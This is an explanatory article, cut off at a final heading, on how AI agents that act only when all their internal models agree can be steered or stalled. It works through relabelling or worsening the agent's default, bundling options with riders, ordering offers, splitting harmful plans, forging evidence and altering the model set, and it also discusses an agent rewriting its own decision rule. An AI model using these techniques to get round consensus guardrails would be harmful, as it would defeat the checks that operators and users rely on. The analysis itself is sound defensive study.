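# Manipulating AI agents that act only when all their models agree: changed defaults, rearranged options and induced disagreement

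## The unanimity rule, the default, and who can interfere with them

The unanimity rule is a way to make decisions when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. An agent that follows it has several models of the world, all of which it treats as plausible, and a default, which is whatever it keeps doing or holding until every model rates another option better. The rule comes from economics, but several kinds of AI system now work in much the same way, because an agent that needs agreement before it acts should make fewer disastrous moves based on one mistaken belief. The need for agreement also means that someone who can change the default, rearrange the options or make the models disagree can sometimes steer or stop the agent, even though it follows its rule exactly.

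### Bewley's rule

Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale, proposed the rule in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). The title refers to Frank Knight, who had separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or counts them as exactly equal. Bewley dropped that assumption, so an agent that doesn't know the odds may have no ranking of two options. To settle what the agent does then, he assumed inertia, which means that the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo.

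Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, give the rule in a compact form. Call the default s, the alternative f and the model set M, where each model m in M is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. The agent replaces s with f if and only if

EU(f, m) > EU(s, m) for every m in M,

where EU(f, m) is the expected utility of f under the probabilities of m. A single failure keeps s in place. Only one utility function appears in the formula, so the models disagree about facts and never about what the agent wants.

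Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory, and its default is to keep ordering from the present supplier. Switching to a new supplier would be worth 5 more than the default if the new firm delivers on time, and 5 less if it doesn't. Under model P, the chance of on-time delivery is 90%, so the expected gain from switching is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = +4. Under model Q, the chance is 40%, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. With P's figure first, switching is worth (+4, −1), measured against the original default at (0, 0). The agent refuses to switch because switching is worse than the default under Q. If the present supplier now offers a discount worth 3 whatever happens, that option is worth (+3, +3), and the agent takes it.

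Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so an option that beats the default under both P and Q also beats it under every mixture of the two, and only the extreme models need checking. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) uses such mixtures to explain the rule's name: a group of experts who act only when they all agree behaves like one Bewley agent whose set contains every mixture of their opinions. In the factory example, switching breaks even at a 50% chance of on-time delivery, so a single model that puts the chance at or below 50% is enough to block the switch.

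Options like the switch and the default are incomparable, because one model favours the first and another favours the second. This is different from indifference. An indifferent agent would accept any improvement, however slight, but this agent still refuses the switch when 0.5 is added to it, making it (+4.5, −0.5). John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives the simpler example of a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and any change needs both votes, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. Similarly, if the factory agent had started with the new supplier, it would refuse to go back, because P would count the return as a loss of 4.

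Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) point out in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that criminal courts work similarly. In many cases prosecutors can't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court settles these with the default verdict of "not guilty". Civil courts have no such obvious default, so they need some way of ranking every pair of claims.

### One model, the worst case, and unanimity

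An agent that maximises expected utility under P alone switches supplier, since +4 beats both 0 and +3. Under Q alone it takes the discount. A worst-case maximiser compares the lowest figure for each option. In this example it agrees with the unanimity rule, because the lowest figure for switching (−1) is below the default's 0 and the lowest for the discount (+3) is above it. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proved a general version of this agreement for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards. Their method looks for the policy with the largest improvement over a baseline policy that is guaranteed under every model in the set. If the agent knows exactly how its baseline behaves, this is the same as ordinary worst-case maximising.

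Worst-case maximisation and unanimity can lead to different choices when the default's value is itself uncertain. Suppose the present supplier is worth 10 under P and 2 under Q, in absolute terms, and a rival is worth 9 and 4. The worst-case maximiser moves to the rival, because 4 is more than 2. The unanimity agent stays, because switching loses 1 under P. The unanimity agent never switches when the worst-case maximiser would stay, because an option that beats the default under every model also has a higher minimum. Unanimity is therefore the stricter of the two rules, but Echenique and colleagues study one that is stricter still, under which the new option at its worst must beat the old one at its best. A rival worth 12 and 5 would pass Bewley's unanimity test and fail theirs, since 5 is less than 10.

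A difference that matters more for manipulation is that worst-case maximising ranks all the options. Apart from exact ties, the agent picks the same option whichever one it already holds, so it has no default for anyone to tamper with. Gilboa and colleagues derive both rules from the same set of probabilities and treat them as answers to different questions. Unanimity identifies choices the agent can convince others are right, while the worst-case rule identifies choices others can't convince the agent are wrong.

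### Why AI designers want it

The appeal is clearest for an agent that can delete files or send messages. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, describe an agent told to clear out temporary files and send a completion note. According to its memory, a certain folder is disposable and a certain address is approved. The memory may be right, but somebody may since have turned the folder into shared storage, or planted the address. SafeCommit keeps every such possible "world" that passes a statistical plausibility test, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. When an action is blocked, the system can run a quick check, such as looking up who owns the folder. If the checks don't settle the matter, it defers, asks for approval or abstains. SafeCommit requires an action to be safe, while Bewley's rule requires it to be better than the default, but under both rules a single model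 that fails the test is enough to block the action.

In the pair's simulation, an agent that trusted the most likely world ended 41.2% of episodes with an unsafe action. Requiring agreement across all retained worlds, with no checks allowed, cut that to 2.5%, but the agent then fell back to inaction in 52.8% of episodes and finished only 44.7% of its tasks. With up to two checks per episode, it finished 97.4% of its tasks, with an unsafe rate of 2.6%. Each episode had between three and six candidate worlds and the checks always returned the truth, so these figures are a poor guide to how a deployed agent would perform. They do give a sense of how much of the safety came from not acting and how much the agent depends on being able to check.

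SafeCommit is one of several run-time guardrails, which inspect each action just before it happens. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a system for computer-use agents in which a second model labels every proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If an action is blocked, the agent gets a short explanation and tries again. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose judging actions by a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), Kalai, Kalai and Zamir draw outputs from several models and abstain when there is too little agreement. The idea predates today's agents. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016), Fereshte Khani and colleagues had a learned system answer only when every hypothesis consistent with its training data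 gave the same answer.

Another motive is the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off. Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences for this, and his proposal prompted Wentworth and David Lorell to return to the subject in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

Agreement is a weaker safeguard when the models make the same mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had language models from different developers solve the same problems independently and measured how often they all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on two sets of competition mathematics problems, but it happened 3% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten choices per question. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a predictive model more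 influence over an agent's decisions didn't steadily improve safety either, across four underlying language models and two test environments.

### Channels and parties

Four things can change what a unanimity agent does: the default, the options, the evidence and the model set.

The default is the simplest to interfere with. If somebody moves the factory's account to the new supplier without asking, the agent now holds (+4, −1) and won't go back. Q's objection was enough to prevent the switch before, but it can't reverse it.

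As for the options, a package can win approval when its parts don't. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that a mixture of two refused gambles may be one the agent accepts. Take a third supplier worth (−1, +4), which P rejects. Splitting the order evenly between that firm and the new one is worth (+1.5, +1.5), if the gains scale with the order, and both models approve. Here the mixture is simply a sensible hedge, but it was whoever drew up the menu that made it available. The same paper points to a gap in Bewley's rule: it gives no guidance when several options beat the status quo. Between (+3, +3) and (+5, +1) the agent needs some further rule, and anyone who knows that rule can plan around it. (Petrik and colleagues' method would take the first, for its larger guaranteed margin.)

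Evidence changes the probabilities inside each model. If forged delivery records raise Q's estimate from 40% to 55%, the values of the switch become (+4, +0.5), and the agent switches. Forged complaints can stop the agent from switching, and they need to lower only one model's estimate to 50%.

The model set determines which ratings count. If someone removes Q, P's rating alone decides. If someone adds a model R that gives the new supplier a 30% chance, R rates the switch at −2 and blocks it, even if Q's rating has already been changed to favor it. Akewar and Ranjan simulated accidental damage of this kind by leaving the true world off the list of candidates in about 10% of episodes. Unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, because the remaining worlds could all support the same wrong action. In a real system, the evidence and the model set are hard to separate, since the evidence often determines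 which models stay in the set. A planted record may shift one model's numbers and cause another model to be removed.

The parties who might do any of this differ mostly in what they can change. An outside attacker can usually change the evidence: web pages, documents, tool outputs, an agent's stored memory. The operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent, sets the default, the options and the inputs, so it doesn't need to break in. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, argue that accepting a default can be reasonable, because somebody chose it and the choice may carry information. An employee who knows little about pensions might do well to accept the standard contribution on the form, on the assumption that a benevolent administration made the usual choice the default. The argument depends on that assumption, which fails if the form's designer earns a commission.

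A hostile model in the set can misstate its ratings. Acting alone, it can block any action but can't force one through, because every other model still has to approve.

The last party is the agent itself, which may change its own rule. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two people, John and David, who must agree on every change of pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Compared with mushroom, anchovy is worth 1 less to John and 2 more to David, so John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy. If they already have anchovy, switching to pepperoni would leave David 1 worse off, so he vetoes it. If each promised, before any offers arrived, to give up a veto with a well-chosen probability, both would do better on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to bind or rewrite itself until its preferences are complete, and such an agent would lose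 the inertia its designers wanted. They concede that the argument assumes both members expect the same offers. The models in a model set make different predictions, so it's unclear how much of the argument applies to them.

All these parties want to make the agent either do something or do nothing. Standard security taxonomies make a similar distinction. NIST (2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals. A NIST presentation by Vassilev distinguishes between availability breakdown, which disrupts timely and reliable access to a model, integrity violations, which make its output wrong, and misuse, which gets round the owner's restrictions.

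Under the unanimity rule, causing an action and blocking one can require manipulating different numbers of models. Suppose an agent has ten models and four of them object to a payment. A thief who wants the payment made has to get all four to approve it. If all ten approve, a saboteur who wants to stop the payment has to get only one to object.

Doing nothing, though, means staying with the default, and the default can include taking actions. The factory agent keeps placing orders with its present supplier while its models disagree. If that supplier has begun sending false invoices, it benefits when the disagreement continues.

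## Changing what counts as the default

The unanimity rule guarantees that every later default scores higher than the first under every model, as long as the set of models stays fixed and the default changes only through swaps the agent accepts.

The proof takes a few lines. Let s₀ be the first default and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ the ones that follow. The agent accepted each swap, so

EU(sₖ₊₁, m) > EU(sₖ, m) for every model m in M and every step k.

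Every model rates each new default above the previous one, so by transitivity every model rates sₙ above s₀.

For the factory agent, this means that no series of offers can lead it in a circle or take it from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). A package may include a harmful component, and the order of the offers may affect where the agent ends up, but the final outcome will score higher than the start under both P and Q. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, credit the economist Michael Mandler with a similar result. In simple settings, when agents keep to the status quo in this way, their choices don't lead to dominated outcomes, meaning outcomes worse than another they could have had.

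The guarantee makes sense only if the ratings stay the same when the default changes. Behavioural economists usually assume instead that a person's preferences shift with what the person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that nobody can then judge whether a decision left the person better or worse off. He suggests that unchanging but incomplete preferences could also explain why people tend to keep what they have. The guarantee also covers only losses, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent that never trades between incomparable options still follows a dominated strategy, because it passes up gains.

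### Relabelling

The proof assumes that the agent approved every change of default. Relabelling changes the default without the agent's approval, and an intruder, the operator or even the agent itself may do it.

Suppose the factory could buy a large stockpile of spare parts. Buying it would lose 4 if the new supplier is punctual and gain 6 if the supplier is late, because a shortage would raise the price of parts. With the same chances of punctual delivery as before, the expected value of buying is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 6 = −3 under P and 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 6 = +2 under Q. If the default is (0, 0), the agent refuses (−3, +2) because it is worse than the default under P.

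Somebody then edits the agent's settings to make the stockpile the default. Going back to the present supplier would be worth +3 under P and −2 under Q, so the agent keeps the stockpile, just as it kept the new supplier after somebody moved its account there.

Relabelling the default is a less effective way to impose options that every model dislikes. If somebody labels (−1, −1) as the default while (0, 0) is still on offer, both models approve the move back and the agent makes it. A check that blocks a new default only when every model rates it below the previous one is still too weak, because a manipulator can get past it in two steps. In the table, the final default is the present supplier with a service fee of 1 that buys nothing.

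| Default in force | P's rating | Q's rating | Change under P | Change under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present supplier | 0 | 0 | | |
| Stockpile | −3 | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Present supplier plus fee | −1 | −1 | +2 | −3 |

Each change passes the check because one model rates it as an improvement, but both models rate the final default below the original one. If the contract without the fee is still available, the agent will go back to it. If that contract has lapsed, which is quite likely when the first relabelling involved cancelling it, the loss lasts. The default can also keep getting worse without limit. Another pair of steps, through (−4, +1), takes it to (−2, −2).

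The guarantee is that every later default is better than the first under every model. Only requiring each relabelling to improve the default under every model restores this guarantee, because a single relabelling that makes the default worse under one model breaks it.

Checking each new default against all earlier ones can still provide a weaker guarantee. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on agents of this general kind, proposes that the agent choose, from the plans it finds acceptable, one that no other acceptable plan previously dominated. The essay proves that this rule keeps the agent from accepting sure losses or forgoing sure gains, even under uncertainty. The rule governs the agent's own choices, whereas someone else does the relabelling, but the same idea works as a check. If a new default must not be unanimously worse than *any* earlier default, (−1, −1) fails because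 (0, 0) was an earlier default, but the stockpile still passes.

### The default as part of the choice problem

*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) formally models agents whose choices depend on which option is labelled the default. A choice problem is a pair (S, x), where S is the menu and x is the default, the option on the menu that the agent already holds. The agent may choose differently from the same menu if x changes. The main axiom is that if the agent would choose y from a menu when x is the default, it would choose only y from that menu if y were the default.

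*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) restates the theory with simpler axioms and derives a two-stage procedure. The agent behaves as though it scored every option on several criteria. It first discards every option that scores below the default on any criterion, then chooses the remaining option with the highest total score. If no other option remains, it keeps the default. If there is no default, it skips the first stage and chooses the option with the highest total score from the whole menu.

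Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, extends this to uncertainty, where the criteria are expected utilities under different probability models. His agent leaves its default only for an option that does at least as well under every model and better under at least one, which is slightly looser than the unanimity rule. Ortoleva starts from the inertia and shows that, given his other axioms, it must come from an incomplete ranking, which Bewley had simply assumed. He also adds a rule, missing from Bewley's theory, for choosing among several options that beat the default. In the simplest version of his theory, the agent ranks them by expected utility under a single best-guess probability distribution from inside the model set, and it uses the same distribution when it has no default.

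People tend to choose the way the procedure describes. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch in which almost half the participants picked the first of two goods when they had a free choice. When Knetsch gave participants that good at the start and let them exchange it for the other, around 90% kept it.

Someone who relabels the default can also exploit the second stage. Suppose the agent's best guess is the plain average of P and Q, and it has three options: the present supplier at (0, 0), the switch to the new supplier at (+4, −1), and a small discount at (+1, +1). The averages are 0, 1.5 and 1. With the present supplier as the default, the switch is ruled out because it is worse under Q, and the agent takes the discount. If somebody instead records a halt in production, worth (−2, −2), as the default, all three options beat it under both models and survive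 the first stage. The agent then takes the switch because it has the highest average. The switch is still worse than the present supplier under Q, but the first stage now compares it with the halt instead.

So a false default can steer the agent even if the agent never chooses it. This happens because both theories assume that a sufficiently bad default has no influence on the final choice. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of a person who has job offers in Boston and San Diego and will be homeless if they take neither. Homelessness doesn't help them decide between the two cities, so they should choose as if there were no default. This is sensible if the person really will be homeless, but if the default is made up, the agent drops its caution for no reason.

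The light check would catch this trick, since both models rate (−2, −2) below (0, 0). It would miss a decoy worth (+1, −2), because P rates that decoy above the present supplier. The switch beats this second decoy under both models, and it still has the highest average of the options that beat it under both.

Relabelling can also change how cautious the agent seems in general. Ortoleva proves that an agent with a sure thing as its default is strictly more averse to uncertainty than the same agent with no default. When the default is a gamble, the effect is mixed, because the agent may prefer an uncertain option that beats its default to a safe one that doesn't. He cites an experiment in which people given a bet at unknown odds tended to keep it when they could exchange it for one with known odds. A manipulator who wants an agent to hold a risky position may therefore find it easier to make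 that position the default than to argue for it.

### False labels and ambiguous descriptions

These theories take the default as known. Masatlioglu and Ok say in a footnote that they assume it is observable, and Ortoleva supplies it from outside the model. An AI agent has to read its default from somewhere, perhaps a settings file, an entry in its memory or a preselected box on a web form. Anyone who can write to that source can give the agent a false default.

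Language-model agents mostly don't follow a unanimity rule, but researchers have started to test whether a label alone can sway them. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) adapts a game in which the player chooses among baskets of prizes. In half the games, the agent can first accept or decline one basket marked as the default. The default is always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, so it is worth the most if all the prizes are worth the same. Accepting it can be reasonable, since players in the original experiment with people lost 2 points for each cell they uncovered. An attacker would instead label a bad basket as the default.

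*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) examines preselected options in graphical interfaces. An agent has to notice the preselection and carry it through several planning steps before acting on it, so a bias that appears in a single text prompt may not persist in a graphical interface.

If the default is described loosely enough, someone can change it without falsifying anything. "Keep to the default" could mean doing nothing, continuing the current plan, or following the last approved policy. For the factory agent, these might mean placing no orders, reordering from the present supplier, or going back to a firm that a manager approved last spring. Whoever settles the meaning after the models have disagreed in effect chooses what the agent does. Asking the models to settle it may not help. Chambers and Melkonyan drop the usual assumption of a fixed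 starting point and let each agent pick its own from a range of feasible ones. They find that there can be a continuum of defensible choices, none of which the agent prefers to the others.

Researchers who work on side effects have run into the same ambiguity. Their agents receive a reward for the task minus a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline, and someone has to choose that baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes three candidates: the state of the world when the agent started, the state it would be in now if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. These agents don't need agreement among models, but the baseline works much like a default.

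None of the three is reliably safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that doing nothing is fine for a cleaning robot but would probably cause a crash if the agent were driving on a highway. Returning to the starting state doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. They suggest that experts could design a safe fallback policy for such tasks, but say this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the general problem open.

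### Making the default worse

A manipulator can also keep the same default but make it worse. Suppose the present supplier adds charges to the existing contract, so that both models rate staying on it at −5 instead of 0, and then offers a "premium" contract that both rate at −4. The agent signs because both models prefer the premium contract to staying. It would have refused the same contract before the supplier added the charges.

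Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the underlying logic for local referendums. An official, whom they call the setter, wants the largest possible budget and proposes one figure to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level. Nobody else can make a proposal, so the voters approve any figure that a majority rates at least as high as the fallback. The setter can therefore get a larger budget when the fallback is worse for the voters.

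Their proof considers each voter separately. Anyone who would accept a proposal when the fallback is good will also accept it when the fallback is worse, so a proposal never loses votes as the fallback gets worse. They assume majority rule, but the same argument applies to unanimity. The setter then needs every model's vote instead of a majority, so the fallback has to be bad under every model. If staying on the old contract were worth (−5, −2), Q would veto the premium contract at (−4, −4).

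One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But with a setter in charge, the approved spending rises as the old bridge gets worse. Below a certain condition, the voters approve a project larger than any of them wants, because no smaller one is on the ballot.

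In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback and the setter can't change it. A supplier can change the fallback by adding charges to its own contract, and an operator can do so by worsening the consequences of inaction. The incentive to do this already appears in their paper's discussion of zero-base budgeting, a proposed reform under which government programmes would periodically have to justify their spending from nothing. The reform was meant to eliminate waste, but Romer and Rosenthal suggest that it could strengthen agencies whose programmes nobody is willing to lose, because a threatened budget of zero makes almost any request look acceptable.

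Unlike relabelling the default, actually making it worse works on nearly any agent. A worst-case maximiser, which has no default to relabel, would also take −4 over −5, and so would an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. But the unanimity rule gives the agent no reason to look for alternatives. If another firm offers (−1, −1), that also beats the damaged contract, but the rule alone doesn't make the agent take it. Chambers and Melkonyan use a version that requires the agent to choose an option that beats the default and isn't beaten by anything else on the menu. This version rules out the premium contract once the better offer is on the menu, so the supplier also has to keep competing offers out.

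### Protecting the default

The obvious defence against a false label is a time-stamped record of the default, kept where the people who supply the agent's inputs can't alter it. If the standing plan recorded on 1 March was to order from the present supplier, a later note labelling the stockpile as the standing plan doesn't change the default. The record also helps against ambiguity, provided it specifies an action rather than just "carry on as before".

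Another defence is to treat every change of default as a swap that all the models must approve. This fully restores the guarantee, so the stockpile, the fee and both decoys no longer work. It does not prevent the extra charges on the old contract, because no label has changed there.

To resist those, the agent would have to compare offers with the value the default had when it was recorded, which was (0, 0). It would then refuse the premium contract, and a supplier that knew this in advance would have nothing to gain from the charges. But refusing leaves the agent at (−5, −5), which both models rate 1 below the contract. If costs rose because of a fire or a drought rather than pressure on the factory, the agent takes that loss and gets nothing in return. So the defence is worth having only if the agent can tell a threat from bad luck, or if threats are common enough to justify the occasional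 mistake.

Old defaults also become outdated for ordinary reasons. Suppose the present supplier's service has declined, so P now rates staying at −6, while Q, relying on the firm's promises, rates it at +1. The operator wants to make a rival worth (0, 0) the new default. P would gain 6 and Q would lose 1, so Q blocks the change. A requirement that stops an attacker from moving the default also stops an honest operator, and the harm grows for as long as one model rates the old arrangement highly. The check against all earlier defaults would allow this operator's change, but it would also allow one by an attacker with a stockpile to sell.

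Research on side effects illustrates what a badly chosen time stamp can do. An agent whose baseline is the starting state has an incentive to reverse changes, even those caused by other people or natural processes, which *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. An agent whose baseline is a world in which it never acted has a reason to undo its own work. In the standard example, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls, and then puts the vase back on the belt. It's therefore probably better to record a unanimity agent's default as a policy, such as "order from this firm", than as a state of the world that the agent might try to restore.

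A baseline that moves forward with every action avoids the undoing, but it makes each new state the starting point, including any changes an attacker has just made. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a test environment for side effects, warns that such a baseline may also make agents less likely to act when safety requires it. Lindner and colleagues add that people sometimes want an agent to undo its actions. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, in case the wind knocks over a vase inside. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows desirable undoing and prevents the undesirable kind.

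A default could instead expire after a set period, but then something has to replace it. If the replacement is to do nothing, the agent faces the same problem as zero-base budgeting, and whoever makes the next offer has a strong bargaining position.

Oregon has used both a very old default and a recent one. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, a school district there could raise a base amount tied to its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, without asking its voters. Districts that had spent little in 1916 had a tiny fallback six decades later, and in many it was zero. From 1987 to 1990, the state had a "safety net" that gave a district at least the previous year's budget, in nominal terms, if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the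 fallback. A fallback based on last year's budget can't become as outdated as one based on 1916 spending, but it carries forward whatever the setter got approved the year before.

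## Bundling, splitting and ordering the options

Even if nobody can change the default or the models, the operator still decides which options the agent sees, how to package them and when to present each one. The operator can use these choices to stop the agent from acting when it could have gained, to take most of the gain from a deal it accepts, or to pick which of several good outcomes it gets. If the agent evaluates its options carelessly, the operator can also lead it into a loss that every model would have rejected.

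### Bundles and riders

Let A be the switch to the new supplier, worth (+4, −1) as before. Suppose an insurer sells a policy, B, on the firm's punctuality, which anyone can buy, whether or not they are a customer of the firm. With B, the factory loses 2 if the firm is punctual and gains 8 if it is late. B is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1 under P and 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 8 = +4 under Q.

Q blocks the switch and P blocks the insurance, so an agent that considers the offers separately refuses both. Together they are worth +3 under both models, because they bring in exactly 3 whether the firm is punctual (5 − 2) or late (8 − 5). An operator can therefore get the agent to accept both offers by presenting them as a package, or to refuse both by presenting them separately.

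Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, bases an argument on two bets. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 otherwise, while Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. If an agent's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A ranges from +$12.50 to −$5 and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10, so under the unanimity rule the agent refuses each bet and misses the sure $5. The agent in the argument knows in advance that it will be offered both bets and that its opinion about the rain won't change. Elga thinks refusing both is plainly irrational and concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities, but he admits that he has no further argument for anyone who finds the double refusal acceptable.

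The operator can also add a rider to the package. Let R be a handling fee, worth (−2, −2), that goes to a company the operator owns. A and B together are worth (+3, +3) without the fee and (+1, +1) with it. Both models still approve, because approval depends on whether the package is better than the default, not on whether it would be better without the fee. A fee that lowers the package's value equally under every model will pass if it is smaller than the package's smallest gain under any model, so a fee of 2.99 would also pass here. Romer and Rosenthal's setter inflates a budget in much the same way.

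Approval of a package is weak evidence of support for its parts. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, study majority votes on bundles of yes-or-no issues. In one example, seven voters unanimously reject a bundle of nine issues even though seven of the issues have majority support. They calculate that even a unanimous vote guarantees the result the majority prefers on only two or three issues.

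Unanimous approval of a bundle by the agent's models guarantees little about its individual components. If the components' values simply add up, it shows only that each model assigns a positive value to at least one of them.

Random bundles did little harm in simulations by Jones and colleagues, but bundles chosen by a hostile agenda-setter did more. The simulations used 1,000 committees of 31 people, drawn from a survey of American voters, and gave each committee 11 political issues. In every committee, the setter could group the issues so that most were decided against the majority's preference, usually seven or eight of the 11. The setter has to know every voter's preferences to do this. That's a demanding assumption for a legislature, but an operator who can read the agent's logs may see each model's rating of every offer.

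### The order of the offers

From (0, 0), the agent would accept an offer worth (+5, +1) or one worth (+1, +5). If an offer worth (+2, +2) comes first, the agent takes it and then refuses the other two, because moving to (+5, +1) would lose 1 under Q and moving to (+1, +5) would lose 1 under P. Whichever of the three offers comes first is the final outcome. An operator can therefore choose the outcome by choosing the order, which is useful if it has to show the agent every offer, perhaps because company rules require three quotes. If it can leave offers out, it can just show the one it wants.

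Order makes no difference if one offer beats all the others under every model. The agent would take such an offer, such as (+6, +6), whenever it arrived and then keep it. Order matters only if the menu has at least two acceptable, incomparable offers that nothing else on the menu beats.

Language models show a similar pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented menus in two mirror-image layouts and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. Position had no effect when one option was clearly better, but it decided 14% of the comparisons that involved a trade-off and 42% of those between options designed to be equally valuable. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sales cues had little influence. The effect was much larger in *The Default Trap* (2026),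 where reversing a list of accounts cut tool-using agents' selection of their usual choice by 63 to 98 percentage points.

The closest experiment to the three offers is *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI assistants buy from businesses. Every model it tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. Second and third proposals often won 7% of the business or less. These assistants seem to have accepted the first tolerable offer without comparing offers. A unanimity agent does compare them, but it also keeps the first one if the rest are incomparable with it.

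Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, model voters who see the options one at a time. A voter approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything that voter has already approved, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose two voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, they approve only that, and b wins by three to two. If everyone sees a first, all five approve a and three also approve b, so a wins by five to three. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that order can change the result under every voting rule except those that give the same result whatever the votes.

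In their model, voters compare new options with earlier ones because of a psychological bias, and each voter has a separate anchor. In a unanimity agent, the rule itself requires the comparison, and all the models compare new offers with the same current default. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to such an agent, but the three offers above show that order still matters for it.

They also show that a planner who knows nothing about the voters' preferences can't safely manipulate standard approval voting, where "safely" means that the chosen order never does worse than another, whatever the voters want. But even limited information, such as how many voters find each option acceptable, can make manipulation possible again. The result also assumes that the planner has a complete ranking of the possible outcomes. A seller who cares only about whether the agent ends up with its own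 offer has an easier problem, because going first is always the best choice, even if the seller knows nothing about the models. Going first secures the deal if every model prefers the offer to the default and no rival beats the offer under every model. Otherwise, no order would.

### Splitting a harmful plan

Suppose the factory keeps a stock of spare parts and also pays a backup supplier. Selling the stock is worth (+1, +1), because the backup supplier could cover a shortage. Cancelling the backup contract is also worth (+1, +1), because the stock could cover one. Doing both is worth (−5, −5), because a single late delivery would then halt production. An agent following the unanimity rule would reject the whole plan, so an operator who wants it carried out proposes the steps separately.

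This fails if the agent judges the cancellation with the sale already counted. Its default is then (+1, +1), and cancelling would take it to (−5, −5), a loss of 6 under both models. But if it judges the cancellation in isolation, as though the stock were still in the warehouse, it sees a gain of 1, accepts, and ends up 5 below its original default under both models.

The agent has easily made the mistake of applying the right rule to the wrong numbers. Two copies of the agent might each consider one step at the same time, and each would correctly observe that the other safeguard was still in place. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions could make the same mistake alone. A time-stamped record of the default can also mislead the agent if it treats the record as a description of the present. A record from 1 March would list both the stock and the backup contract, whatever has happened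 since. The agent can still compare outcomes with that record, but it must work out where each step leads from its current situation. It would be sensible for the agent to consider one change at a time and update its beliefs about the world before considering the next.

Jones and colleagues describe another way of splitting a plan, which works even if nobody makes a mistake. Three vegetarians, three meat-eaters and one person who likes everything vote on a pizza with all the toppings, and reject it by six to one. The seller then proposes the meat toppings and the vegetable toppings separately, and each passes by four to three. When Jones and colleagues split random bundles in two, this complete reversal happened in roughly 3% to 9% of cases.

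The pizza seller example depends on majority rule. Under the unanimity rule, if every model approves both halves of a plan and the values of the halves add up, every model also approves the whole plan. Jones and colleagues assume that values add up, with no issue's value depending on another. So a manipulator can get a rejected plan past a unanimity agent by splitting it only if the steps interact and the agent overlooks the interaction.

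### What a veto prevents

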